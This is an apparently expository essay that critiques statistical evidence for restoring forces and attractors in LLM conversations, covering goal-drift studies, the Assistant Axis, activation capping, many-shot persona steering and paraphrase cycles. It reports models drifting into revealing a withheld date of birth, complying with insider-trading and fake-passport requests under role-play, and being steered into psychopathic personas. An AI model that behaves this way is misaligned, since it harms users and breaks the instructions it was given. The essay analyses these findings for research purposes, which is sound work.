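A researcher who observes this process once per turn sees exactly a first-order autoregressive recurrence, or AR(1):

xₜ₊₁ = m + φ(xₜ − m) + εₜ, where φ = e^(−θ).

The coefficient φ is the share of a displacement that remains after one turn. With φ = 0.8, half of the displacement is gone after about three turns. With φ = 0, the score is a fresh draw around m at every turn, and with φ = 1 nothing pulls it back, so it follows a random walk. An AR(1) recurrence can also have a negative φ, which sends the score to the opposite side of m at each turn, in swings that grow if φ is below −1. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process cannot do this, because e^(−θ) is always positive.

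The spread of an ensemble distinguishes a restoring force from a random walk. If εₜ has variance s² and all runs start from the same value, the variance after t turns is

s²(1 − φ²ᵗ)/(1 − φ²) with a restoring force, and ts² for a random walk.

For φ = 0.8 and s = 1, the variance levels off at about 2.8, whereas the random walk's variance reaches 100 after 100 turns. After three turns the variances are 2.05 and 3, so the two are hard to tell apart in short conversations. The comparison also fails for a measure with fixed limits, such as a judge's score from 0 to 3, because its variance can't grow indefinitely whatever the dynamics.

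### A claimed equilibrium

The best-known claim of a restoring force comes from *Drift No More?*, in which Vardhan Dongre and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference that keeps to the user's goal. At turn t, the test model and GPT-4.1 receive the same history, and Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the test model's token probabilities from GPT-4.1's. The researchers found that Dₜ fluctuated around a level, whereas it is commonly expected to rise steadily as errors compound.

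In one of the two tasks, which lasted eight turns, the models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. From the second turn on, each message added a conflicting request, such as making the text more conversational or including a personal anecdote, and the requests grew more insistent. The other task used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in shops and airlines. The test model played the customer, with a fixed goal and profile, while the service agent's replies stayed the same for every model. In one example of drift, a model told to withhold the customer's date of birth revealed it.

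Some runs included reminders of the original goal. On τ-bench, with reminders at turns 4 and 7, the average divergence fell by 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6% for Qwen 2 7B and 12% for Llama 3.1 70B. A judge model's scores for how well the customer kept to its goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

To look for a restoring force, the researchers regressed the change in divergence on its current level:

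Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

The paper treats a negative slope b as a restoring force because high values then tend to fall. The line crosses zero at D* = −a/b, which the paper calls the equilibrium. Rearranging the equation gives an AR(1) recurrence with φ = 1 + b, shown here next to the paper's results.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | φ = 1 + b | Equilibrium D* | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
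| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.043 | 1.813 | 0.494 | −0.321 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.594 | 0.626 | −0.893 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | −0.049 | 14.788 | 0.494 | −0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | −0.007 | 15.713 | 0.278 | −0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | −0.432 | 20.386 | 0.723 | −0.893 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | −1.444 | 17.568 | 0.538 | −0.821 |

The equilibria are close to the levels the researchers report for the rewriting task, so the fits evidently come from that task's eight turns. A later version of the paper, for a 2026 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, contains the same table.

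### Noise alone gives the same slope

Suppose that nothing pulls the divergence anywhere. At each turn it is a constant c plus independent noise, Dₜ = c + eₜ, and the noise has variance v. The change from one turn to the next is eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, which has variance 2v and a covariance of −v with Dₜ. It follows that

- the slope is −v/v = −1,
- the correlation is −v/√(v × 2v) = −1/√2, or about −0.71, and
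- R² is the square of the correlation, 0.5.

A high value tends to precede a fall simply because most values are lower. The baseline fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B match this pattern almost exactly, with slopes of −0.957 and −1.049 and an R² of 0.494 each. The intercept a then equals c, so the "equilibrium" is just the average of the data.

If divergence is independent noise, its value at one turn carries no information about its value at the next. One could also describe this as a restoring force that cancels every displacement within one turn, but the first description is simpler. Independent noise is the null model, so a model with a restoring force has to explain the data better than it does. Dongre and colleagues didn't compare their equation with independent noise.

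They also derived a limit on the distance from equilibrium:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ).

Here ε is the largest possible noise, δ is the average strength of the reminders, and λ, which must lie between 0 and 1, corresponds to φ. Five of the six fits have a φ outside that range. In four of these, the distance still shrinks, although the divergence crosses its equilibrium every turn. In the fifth, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, φ is −1.444, so the divergence overshoots by 44% more each turn. A displacement of 1 would lead within nine turns to a negative divergence, which is impossible. A negative slope indicates stability only if it is above −2. The limit also fails if the reminders are stronger than the noise, because it eventually requires a distance below zero.

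### Seven points per fit

The rank correlations show how little data the fits probably rest on. For n points without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a point's two ranks. With n = 7 this becomes 1 − Σd²/56, and since Σd² is always even, ρ must be a multiple of 1/28. All six values are: −0.321 is −9/28, −0.536 is −15/28, −0.750 is −21/28, −0.821 is −23/28, and −0.893, which occurs twice, is −25/28. Eight turns give seven changes, so each fit seems to use a single curve of eight values. The text describes the correlations as below −0.7, but two of the six are not.

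Almost any series this short appears to return to a mean, because the regression estimates the mean from the same few points and a short path lies partly above and partly below its own average. By a standard approximation, the average error in the estimate of φ is −(1 + 3φ)/n. For a random walk (φ = 1) with seven points, this is −4/7, so the fitted slope would average about −0.6 even though no force exists.

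In an ordinary t-test on seven points, four of the six slopes would not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Testing against a random walk requires a stricter threshold, which probably only the baseline fit for Llama 3.1 8B would pass. When the researchers resampled whole conversations, the slope stayed negative each time. Resampling accounts for differences between conversations, but it doesn't remove the bias from having so few turns.

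Measurement error adds to the problem. Suppose the true divergence follows a random walk with steps of 0.1, and each measurement adds an independent error of size 1. Over eight turns the true value typically moves by less than 0.3, so the error dominates and the slope is close to −1. A regression on eight turns therefore can't distinguish this slow, unlimited drift from a stable level, even though the true value typically moves by about 3 over 1,000 turns.

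### What the divergence measures

The equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The GPT-4.1 row compares the reference model with itself, so the divergence should be exactly zero, but the text reports values below 0.05, one figure shows a level of about 0.7, and the fitted equilibrium is 1.8. Whatever produced these numbers must also affect the other rows.

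The formula is hard to apply to these pairs of models. It sums over a shared vocabulary, but GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen divide text into different tokens. A researcher could match tokens that spell the same string, or compare the probabilities of whole words, and the results would differ. The calculation also needs GPT-4.1's probability for every token, but OpenAI's interface normally returns only the most probable few. Neither version of the paper explains how the researchers dealt with these problems.

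The size of the divergences suggests that the choice matters. If 15 is an average per token in natural logarithms, the test model's tokens would typically be e¹⁵, or about three million, times less probable under GPT-4.1 than under the test model. So large a gap is implausible for two competent models writing the same three bullet points, but it could result from assigning a tiny probability to every token missing from GPT-4.1's list. If 15 is instead a sum over the whole reply, it is modest, but the sum grows with the reply's length, so a model that exceeds the word limit diverges more for that reason alone.

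Two findings don't depend on the regression. Divergence did not climb steadily within these short conversations, even though the user's requests in the rewriting task became increasingly contradictory. Reminders also helped somewhat, raising the judge's scores for the simulated customers for all three models. These scores are better evidence that reminders help than the divergence is, because a reminder can also lower divergence by making both models' next words more predictable. Neither finding shows that a restoring force exists or what would happen after a hundred turns.

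### Position on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' work on persona provides better-sampled evidence. They prompted three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, ranging from "consultant" to "ghost". They averaged each model's activations over its replies in each role, then subtracted the mean for all the roles from the mean for the default assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position on it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

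The researchers then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophy about AI. For each kind they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated this for every target model with three different models as the user. The target models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and most writing conversations, but moved away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations.

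The average curves resemble a score that approaches a different level in each domain, but the simulated users were not neutral. They were told that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, and the topics specified the user's mood and aims. Such a steady push would move the average even if that model had no dynamics of its own.

To separate the influences, extend the AR(1) recurrence with a term for the user:

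xₜ₊₁ = m + φ(xₜ − m) + βuₜ₊₁ + εₜ.

Here u is the push from the latest user message, β is the model's sensitivity to it, and φ is the share of the earlier position that persists when the message is held fixed. Suppose that φ is zero, so the model follows each message, but the user's messages change slowly, with a correlation of 0.8 between one push and the next. If the push accounts for nearly all the variation in x, regressing the changes in x on its level gives a slope of about −0.2. This slope reflects how users move between subjects, although it looks like a restoring force, and it would disappear if a user never left a subject. A developer can rely on a model to recover by itself only if x still returns toward its mean when the messages don't cause it to.

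Lu and colleagues came close to measuring this. They used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the reply that followed each one. The embeddings accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They concluded that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position.

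The first figure shows that the latest message is a good predictor, but the researchers did not include the previous position as a predictor, so they did not compare the two. A message about panic attacks also reveals that the conversation is about therapy, and this alone predicts a low position, whether or not the model carries its position forward.

The 10% figure doesn't show how strongly position persists between turns either. Suppose that the latest message determines 65% of the variation in position and nothing carries over from earlier turns. If the effects of successive messages have a correlation of about 0.56, because people tend to stay on one subject, the latest message accounts for only about 10% of the change in position. A model with strong persistence could produce the same figure. A regression on both the latest message and the previous position would be more informative,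 and the existing transcripts would provide enough data.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. Across the three models, the position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers to that request (0.39 to 0.52). This could mean that the position persists, but the role instruction also remained in the context and could have caused both the position and the harmful answers.

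One of their case studies looks more like a return. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position fell far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, while requests for practical explanations raised it. After several such requests, the position was back in the normal range. Qwen had complied with every earlier harmful question, but it now refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of an attractor. However, ordinary how-to questions produce assistant-like replies in any conversation, so the messages themselves may have caused the return.

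The researchers also built an artificial limit, called activation capping, which checks a model's position on the axis while it generates text and raises any value below a threshold to that threshold. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. In a diffusion model, the cap is a boundary rather than a restoring force, because it has no direct effect above the threshold. The reduction shows that position on the axis influences behaviour, but the force that keeps the model above the threshold comes from the intervention.

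### Equations for severity and reasoning

Researchers have also written down Langevin equations for language models without starting from a measured return. Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, describes how bias or toxicity might build up while a model reasons. The severity x runs from 0 to 1, and its drift term is

μ(x) = αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ.

The term with α represents the model elaborating on its own earlier bias, β represents the corrective effect of safety training, and γ represents bias that arises spontaneously. The noise, σ₀ + σ₁x, grows with severity. From these functions Carson derives an equation for how the probability density P(x, t) spreads over time, known as the Fokker–Planck equation:

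∂P/∂t = −∂(μP)/∂x + ½ ∂²(σ²P)/∂x².

Carson acknowledges that severity has the Markov property at best approximately. The paper fits no data, so the equation remains a proposal.

Its central prediction doesn't follow from the equation either. Carson describes a phase transition at α = β, with severity settling near 0 when correction is stronger and running away towards 1 when self-reinforcement is stronger. But with γ = 0, the drift term is zero at x = α/(α + β), positive below that level and negative between it and 1, so severity is pulled towards that level. The level is one-third if α = 1 and β = 2, and two-thirds if α = 2 and β = 1. It moves smoothly through one-half as α passes β, and small positive values of γ shift it slightly. A runaway regime would need a drift term that stays positive all the way up to 1.

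Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted data from written-out reasoning rather than conversations. They treated each sentence as one time step, recorded the activations of eight models at the end of each sentence, and reduced them to 40 dimensions that retain about half of the variation. They collected about 40,000 steps from 9,800 chains of reasoning, or about four steps per chain, so the data contain little information about long-run behaviour.

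A single linear equation, the many-dimensional counterpart of AR(1), explained 51% of the variation in the next state. The leftover errors fell into several clusters, which independent normal noise would not produce. The researchers therefore used a model that switched between four regimes according to a hidden Markov chain, with a separate linear drift term and noise for each regime. This raised the explained share to 68% on held-out chains. In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74%, and a version without the dependence on the current state explained 35%.

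This is good evidence against a single Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, at least for sentences. It is weaker evidence for four regimes that correspond to phases of reasoning, because adding clusters to a model usually improves its fit to irregular errors. The researchers also discarded steps smaller than a threshold to reduce jitter. A diffusion moves largely by small steps, so this changes the noise that the equation is supposed to describe. The fitted equations carried over only partly to other models. One fitted to Llama 2 70B on mathematics problems explained 73% of the variation on those problems and 65% on a different task, but 37 to 48% for Mistral 7B.

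In their most relevant experiment, on changes of belief, the researchers inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B at chosen points. After each of about 50 sentences, they measured the probability that the model assigned to a false claim. Most chains either continued to reject the claim or switched abruptly to accepting it. A three-regime model predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma. But it reproduced the sudden switches in simulation only when the researchers added displacements at the points where the prompts occurred. The switches thus came from the inserted text, while the fitted drift term mainly described how the language model settled afterwards.

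### Accumulating evidence

Psychologists use the name "drift-diffusion model" for something else. Their model describes a quick decision, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Evidence x starts at zero and follows

dx = v dt + s dW

until it reaches an upper or lower boundary, which triggers the corresponding answer. The constant v reflects how clear the evidence is. The model predicts both the choice and the time it takes, and it has no restoring force, since evidence adds up until the decision ends. A chatbot replies at every turn whether or not it has reached a boundary, so the part of the model that explains reaction times has no obvious counterpart in a conversation.

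The idea of adding up evidence does have one. Suppose that a model has to choose between its usual persona and another persona, c. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds in favour of c after reading a text is

log-odds = log[p(c)/(1 − p(c))] + log[p(text | c)/p(text | not c)].

If the examples in the text are similar and independent, each adds roughly the same amount to the log-odds, which rise in a straight line. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on three small open models, chiefly Llama 3.1 8B. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no to statements in the persona of, for example, a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability of an answer that matched the persona.

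The log-odds rose steadily, but more slowly than a straight line. For N examples they approximately followed

log-odds = L₀ + κNᵖ,

with p below 1, so each example added less than the one before. Take L₀ = −4, κ = 1 and p = ½ as an illustration. The probability of a matching answer is 2% without examples, 12% after four, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64. The persona seems to switch suddenly, although the underlying quantity has moved smoothly all along. A researcher who saw only the probabilities might wrongly infer a threshold in the dynamics.

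Bigelow and colleagues also added a persona's direction to the activations, which shifted the whole curve by an amount that depended on the steering strength. Their equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. They did not test it on contexts longer than those used in fitting, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after 1,000 examples. In a real conversation, a model's own replies could serve as evidence for a persona and make similar replies more likely. The experiment did not include this feedback, because the researchers supplied all the examples.

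With a restoring force, as in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the effect of one odd reply fades by itself, whereas accumulated evidence remains until contrary evidence outweighs it. If evidence simply adds up, the order of the examples does not matter, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that shuffled coding sessions had about the same effect as the original ones. The early jumps they found fit less well, unless the first few messages carry most of the evidence.

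Reading alone can change a model's stated opinions. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after reading 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. Geng (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, also found shifts after long sessions of talking or reading. Comparing answers before and after shows that the text had an effect, but not whether the change was gradual or a single early jump. Repeating the questions every few thousand words would show which occurred, and following the one-sided text with neutral material would show whether the change fades.

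### Displace, release and measure the return

A physicist can test whether a weight hangs on a spring by pulling it aside, letting go and timing its return, rather than by watching it tremble. Similarly, researchers can test for a restoring force in a conversation between a model and a script by forking the conversation, disturbing one branch and timing its return.

The experiment starts from one context, say at turn 20, and splits into two branches. In the displaced branch the researcher pushes the score away from its usual level for a turn or two. In the control branch the conversation continues undisturbed. After the push, both branches receive the same neutral user messages, which the researcher has written beforehand. With many runs of each branch, the quantity to follow is the difference between their average scores k turns after release, dₖ. For an AR(1) process it is

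dₖ = φᵏd₀.

Both branches share the level m and the user's messages, so m cancels when the branches are compared, as does the effect of the messages if it adds to the score. Independent measurement error also averages out, so it isn't mistaken for a restoring force. The researcher must create the displacement rather than select conversations with extreme scores, because extreme scores are usually followed by more ordinary ones even when the scores are pure noise.

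Suppose the initial displacement is 2 and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. With 200 runs in each branch, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, which is small enough to tell the possible results apart easily. After five turns, a random walk or fully retained evidence would leave a difference of 2, and a restoring force with φ = 0.8 would leave 0.66. If the position depends only on the latest message, the difference would be zero from the first turn after release. A growing difference would mean the model amplifies the disturbance.

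Establishing that a force is linear takes more than one push. Displacements in opposite directions, and a displacement of half the size, should all shrink by the same proportion per turn. The φ estimated from the return should also match, within measurement error, the φ estimated from ordinary fluctuations in undisturbed runs. If the two disagree, the score is probably not Markov, because a deliberate push leaves something in the context that a chance fluctuation doesn't.

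That leftover text needs its own control. If the researcher displaces the persona by inserting an out-of-character reply, the reply stays in the context after release, and the score may recover only because new text gradually outweighs it. Steering the activations for one turn causes the same problem, since the reply written under steering remains. In an extra branch, the researcher could replace that reply with a normal one after the push, which would show how much of the displacement is due to the text. For a standard transformer that rereads only the visible text, the effect should then vanish.

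Finally, the researcher can replace the script with a live simulated user and repeat the comparison. If the score returns faster than before, the user supplies part of the restoring force, perhaps by questioning an odd reply or steering back to the task; if it returns more slowly, the user helps sustain the displacement. Dongre and colleagues ran a rough version of this experiment when they added reminders, which lowered the divergence, and in some cases it rose again in later turns. But the reminders were only three turns apart, which left little time to measure a return.

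## Attractors and basins

A restoring force pulls a score towards one level. Attractors are more general, because a system can have several and each can be a single level or a repeating sequence. Researchers now use the term for repeated paraphrasing, debates between chatbots and mystical exchanges between two copies of Claude. The evidence for attractors is best where a model repeatedly applies one instruction to its own output.

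### From fixed rules to noisy ones

In a deterministic system, a fixed rule F turns each state into the next, xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ). An attractor is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside and that it approaches from every nearby state. Its basin is the set of starting states from which the system approaches it. A limit cycle is an attractor consisting of a sequence of states that the system repeats.

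A fixed state is an attractor only if nearby states move towards it. The rule F(x) = x², for example, leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, but only 0 is an attractor. A system that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and on towards 0. Every start between −1 and 1 leads towards 0, so those numbers are its basin. The state 1 is not an attractor because a system that starts at 0.99 falls towards 0 and one that starts at 1.01 grows without limit.

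Not every cycle is a limit cycle. Under F(x) = −x, every starting number except 0 alternates with its negative. If something pushes the system from 5 to 6, it then alternates between 6 and −6 instead of returning to 5 and −5. Under F(x) = −∛x, a system that starts at 8 goes to −2, 1.26, −1.08 and 1.03, and ends up alternating between 1 and −1. The same happens from any start except 0, so only this second rule has a limit cycle.

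Because sampling is random, a conversation can eventually leave almost any region, so an attractor becomes a region where the conversation stays for a long time. If the probability of leaving is q per turn, the average stay is 1/q turns. With q = 0.002, the average stay is 500 turns, and a conversation in the region has a 96% chance of staying there for the next 20 turns. Short conversations therefore can't show whether a stay is long or permanent. The basin also loses its sharp edge, because each state now has some probability of reaching region A before region B. The edge is where this probability is one half.

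The full text of an ordinary conversation never repeats, so a claim about attractors must concern some summary of it, such as a persona score or an embedding of the latest reply. A stationary distribution for that summary gives the share of time spent in each region, but not how long each visit lasts. Researchers have to show three things to establish an attractor.

1. Arrival: runs from varied starting points, including some well outside the region, end up in it.
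2. Staying: runs remain there much longer than they took to arrive. If 100 runs each spend 20 turns in the region and none leaves, q is probably below 0.15% (3/2,000, a standard 95% limit that assumes q is constant).
3. Return: after a disturbance, runs go back to the region and do not settle wherever the disturbance left them.

### Debates between chatbots

The largest test on conversations is in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping had models debate 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go, for 20 turns each. System prompts instructed one participant to believe the case for a proposal and the other the case against it. Some debates paired a model with itself (self-play), and the others paired two different models (mixed play).

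The researchers embedded every reply as a vector of 384 numbers. To remove the subject matter, they subtracted the average vector for the topic. They then compared the final replies, or endpoints, of eight models in self-play, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, ran for only ten turns. For each model A they calculated a basin separation score,

S(A) = (mean squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model) / W(A),

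where W(A) is the mean squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as a sign that the model has a region of its own.

The score can't fall below 1, however. If B is the nearest other model and D is the distance between the two centres, the formula expands to

S(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A).

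Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Only the last term measures separation, and readers can calculate it from the published spreads. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 is 1 + 1.99 + 1.09, so its centre is about as far from GPT-4o mini's as its own endpoints typically are from their centre. Nemotron's score of 1.50 is 1 + 0.19 + 0.31, so the distance between centres is only about half its typical spread.

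A second measure also shows that the clusters overlap heavily. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and it is 1 for tight, separate groups and 0 for overlapping ones. In a two-dimensional projection of the endpoints, the score was 0.066 when the researchers grouped them by model. Random relabelling almost never produced a value that high, so the differences between models are real but small. Grouping by topic gave −0.032. The researchers had already subtracted each topic's average, which leaves little difference between topics to detect, so these scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that the endpoints group by model rather than by topic.

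### Attractor or house style

A model's endpoints would cluster together even if the model just had a house style that showed in every reply and nothing carried over from one turn to the next. Ko and Geiping tested their clusters by replacing the opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role and by repeating some debates with three different random seeds. The clusters persisted in both tests, and the broad pattern also persisted with a different embedding model. These checks show that the clusters don't come from the role-play, a particular seed or one embedding, but a house style could still explain them because it would also persist through all these changes.

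A completely fixed style is too simple an explanation, because it would separate the models from the first reply, whereas their average paths moved apart gradually. The content of the debates also changed. On a judge model's scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, while the share of rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's argument that was about the conversation itself rose from 0.07 to 0.48.

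Each model's style may still simply vary with the stage of the debate. People also argue at the start of a debate and exchange courtesies at the end, and each model may have its own way of winding down. To test this, researchers could give a model 19 turns of a debate written by other models and ask for the next reply. If that reply immediately fell in the model's usual cluster, a gradual approach to the cluster would not be needed to explain why the model ends up there.

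The debates provide partial evidence of arrival, one of the three requirements. The topics varied, but every debate opened with a similar neutral message, and no run started in another model's region. If all topics led to the same place, the spread between topics should shrink. It shrank for three models and grew for five, changing by a factor of between 0.60 (Gemini Flash) and 2.59 (Claude Opus 4.5). Six of the models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that this turn is the shared opening message. If so, the comparison mixes the opening's wording with the models' replies.

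The evidence on staying is also mixed. The conversations were still moving away from their opening topic when they ended. If they were approaching a region that doesn't depend on the topic, the distance should grow at first and then level off. Some models' wording did level off. The overlap in word sequences between consecutive turns, measured from 0 to 1, settled between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, which ended up repeating nearly the same compliments or slogans. It reached only about 0.2 for Claude and Grok. The researchers did not test for return, which would have required disturbing a run and following it afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to call the repetitive models' wording "attractor-like", but the term remains a hypothesis for the rest.

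Clusters are even weaker evidence when each conversation is measured only at its end, which leaves no path to examine. Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, gave DeepSeek-V3 the 1,000 longest conversations in a public collection and asked at the end of each which part of it was "most alive right now". The answers fell into five clusters, which Bricknell tentatively called attractors. A simple classifier could often predict the cluster from the conversation. This would happen if each conversation had fallen into one of five basins, but equally if the answers just reflected the subject, as they clearly did in a "sensual" cluster that came from near-pornographic chats. One reader pointed out that the emotive question might have created the clusters, and suggested repeating the test with a very different question.

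### How much the partner pulls

Mixed debates offer another view, because a partner pushes a model away from its usual behaviour. Ko and Geiping calculated how much closer two models ended up when they debated each other than when each debated itself. If mA and mB are the endpoints in the mixed debate and sA and sB are those in self-play on the same topic, the contraction is

C = 1 − |mA − mB| / |sA − sB|.

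The mean contraction across 17 pairings was 23.6%, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart, to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Some contraction would occur even without attraction between styles, because two participants in one conversation are discussing the same point at the end, whereas two separate self-play debates may end on different aspects of the topic. Comparing one model's endpoint with its partner's endpoint from a rerun of the same debate would remove that effect.

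The researchers also split each model's movement into two parts. The pull α is how far the model moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's, as a fraction of the line's length. The off-axis movement is its distance from that line, in the same units. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67, though GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner. Haiku pulled all five of its partners more than they pulled it, but the difference with Qwen 3.5 was too small to be certain.

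Even a partner with no influence would appear to exert some pull. The calculation measures movement from one noisy endpoint, sA, and the line starts at that same endpoint. If sA happens to lie far from the model's average in some direction, a fresh run will usually lie closer to the average, and often closer to the partner too. If endpoints vary between reruns with variance v, and the two models' averages are a distance D apart, the pull without any influence is roughly

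α₀ = v/(D² + 2v).

The baseline pull α₀ is one half when the models have the same average and one quarter when D² = 2v. A pull between 0 and 1, which nearly all the endpoints showed, is therefore weak evidence of influence. Replacing the mixed run with a second self-play run would measure α₀ directly.

Ko and Geiping made a similar correction for the off-axis movement and found that most of it is ordinary variation between debates. It averaged 0.82, compared with 0.75 for self-play endpoints from other topics.

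The asymmetry between models is better supported than the size of the pull, because it also appears in the judged traits. In self-play, Claude Haiku comments on the conversation far more than the other models do, and its partners made such comments more than usual when they debated Haiku. In one debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their consensus. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. Such cases show that one model's manner can spread to another. Researchers could find out whether either model would return to its own manner afterwards by replacing its partner with a copy of itself halfway through a mixed debate.

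### Paraphrases that alternate

The strongest case for an attractor comes from repeated paraphrasing, a much simpler process than conversation. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. In each round, the model received only the previous version, and the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable.

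The texts soon began to alternate between two forms. One sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate switched between "In this way" and "In this manner", and between "safeguard" and "protection". To measure the pattern, the researchers used an edit distance d, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and is 0 for identical texts and at most 1. Their score for M rounds is

τ = 1 − (average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i from 3 to M),

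where Tᵢ is the text after round i. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high τ does not by itself show a cycle. The full table of distances does, because even-numbered versions resembled one another more than they resembled the odd-numbered ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. The instruction asks for different wording with the same meaning, and the previous version satisfies it. They found that, over successive rounds, the models gave higher probability both to each new version and to returning from it to the version before. If this explanation is right, a model that must avoid the last two versions instead of one should produce a three-step cycle, because the nearest acceptable text is the one from three rounds earlier. When the researchers added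 the earlier paraphrase to the input, a three-step cycle appeared.

The cycle persisted despite choosing among four prompts at random or rotating between four models. It also persisted at higher temperatures, until the text became nonsense. When 5% of the text was edited after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

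These tests show that the alternation is robust, but they don't quite establish that the chain returns to its earlier texts after an edit. The score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier, so a chain that adopted the edit and then alternated around the new wording would also score highly. Similarly, a system that obeys F(x) = −x keeps alternating after a push, but between new values. To test for return, researchers would have to edit the text once, leave the chain alone and compare the later versions with those from before the edit.

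Each sentence also settles into its own cycle because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning. There are therefore many attractors with narrow basins, which is no evidence that all texts lead to a single state. Keeping the most probable of ten candidates also removes much of the noise. When the researchers chose a candidate at random instead, the alternation weakened. This fits Geng and colleagues' longer paraphrase chains, most of which settled down only without random sampling.

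### The instruction can change the dynamics

If reversibility causes the cycles, a different instruction should produce different behaviour. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared two prompts on one small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt ran in a loop for 50 steps, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations". In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning, and in the other it had to summarise the text and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

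With the first prompt, consecutive versions had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, on a scale adjusted to match human judgments, and similarity to the opening sentence settled near 0.75. With the second prompt, consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the opening sentence was usually below 0.2. Each summary and each abstraction discarded some of the content, so the model could not easily return to an earlier version, whereas negating a sentence twice could have restored it.

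The contrast between the prompts is clear, although it rests on one run of each. The evidence for attractors is weaker, because Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of any stretch of the run in which the texts stay similar, and a slow random walk would also contain such stretches. The number of attractors also depends on the chosen threshold. The same run had five at the strictest setting, two at the middle one and one at the loosest.

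The other loop, which Tacheny describes as "unbounded", can't move away indefinitely because every embedding has length one. Sentences drawn at random from a fixed collection would also form no clusters, even though their distribution would never change. The lack of clusters therefore shows that the steps were large, but not that the text was drifting.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known attractor claim comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. It describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words,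 emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji) or empty messages that stood for silence.

Ko and Geiping write that the whole sequence occurs in more than 90% of conversations, but Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100% covers only the talk of consciousness. In the system card, Anthropic reports only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual ending.

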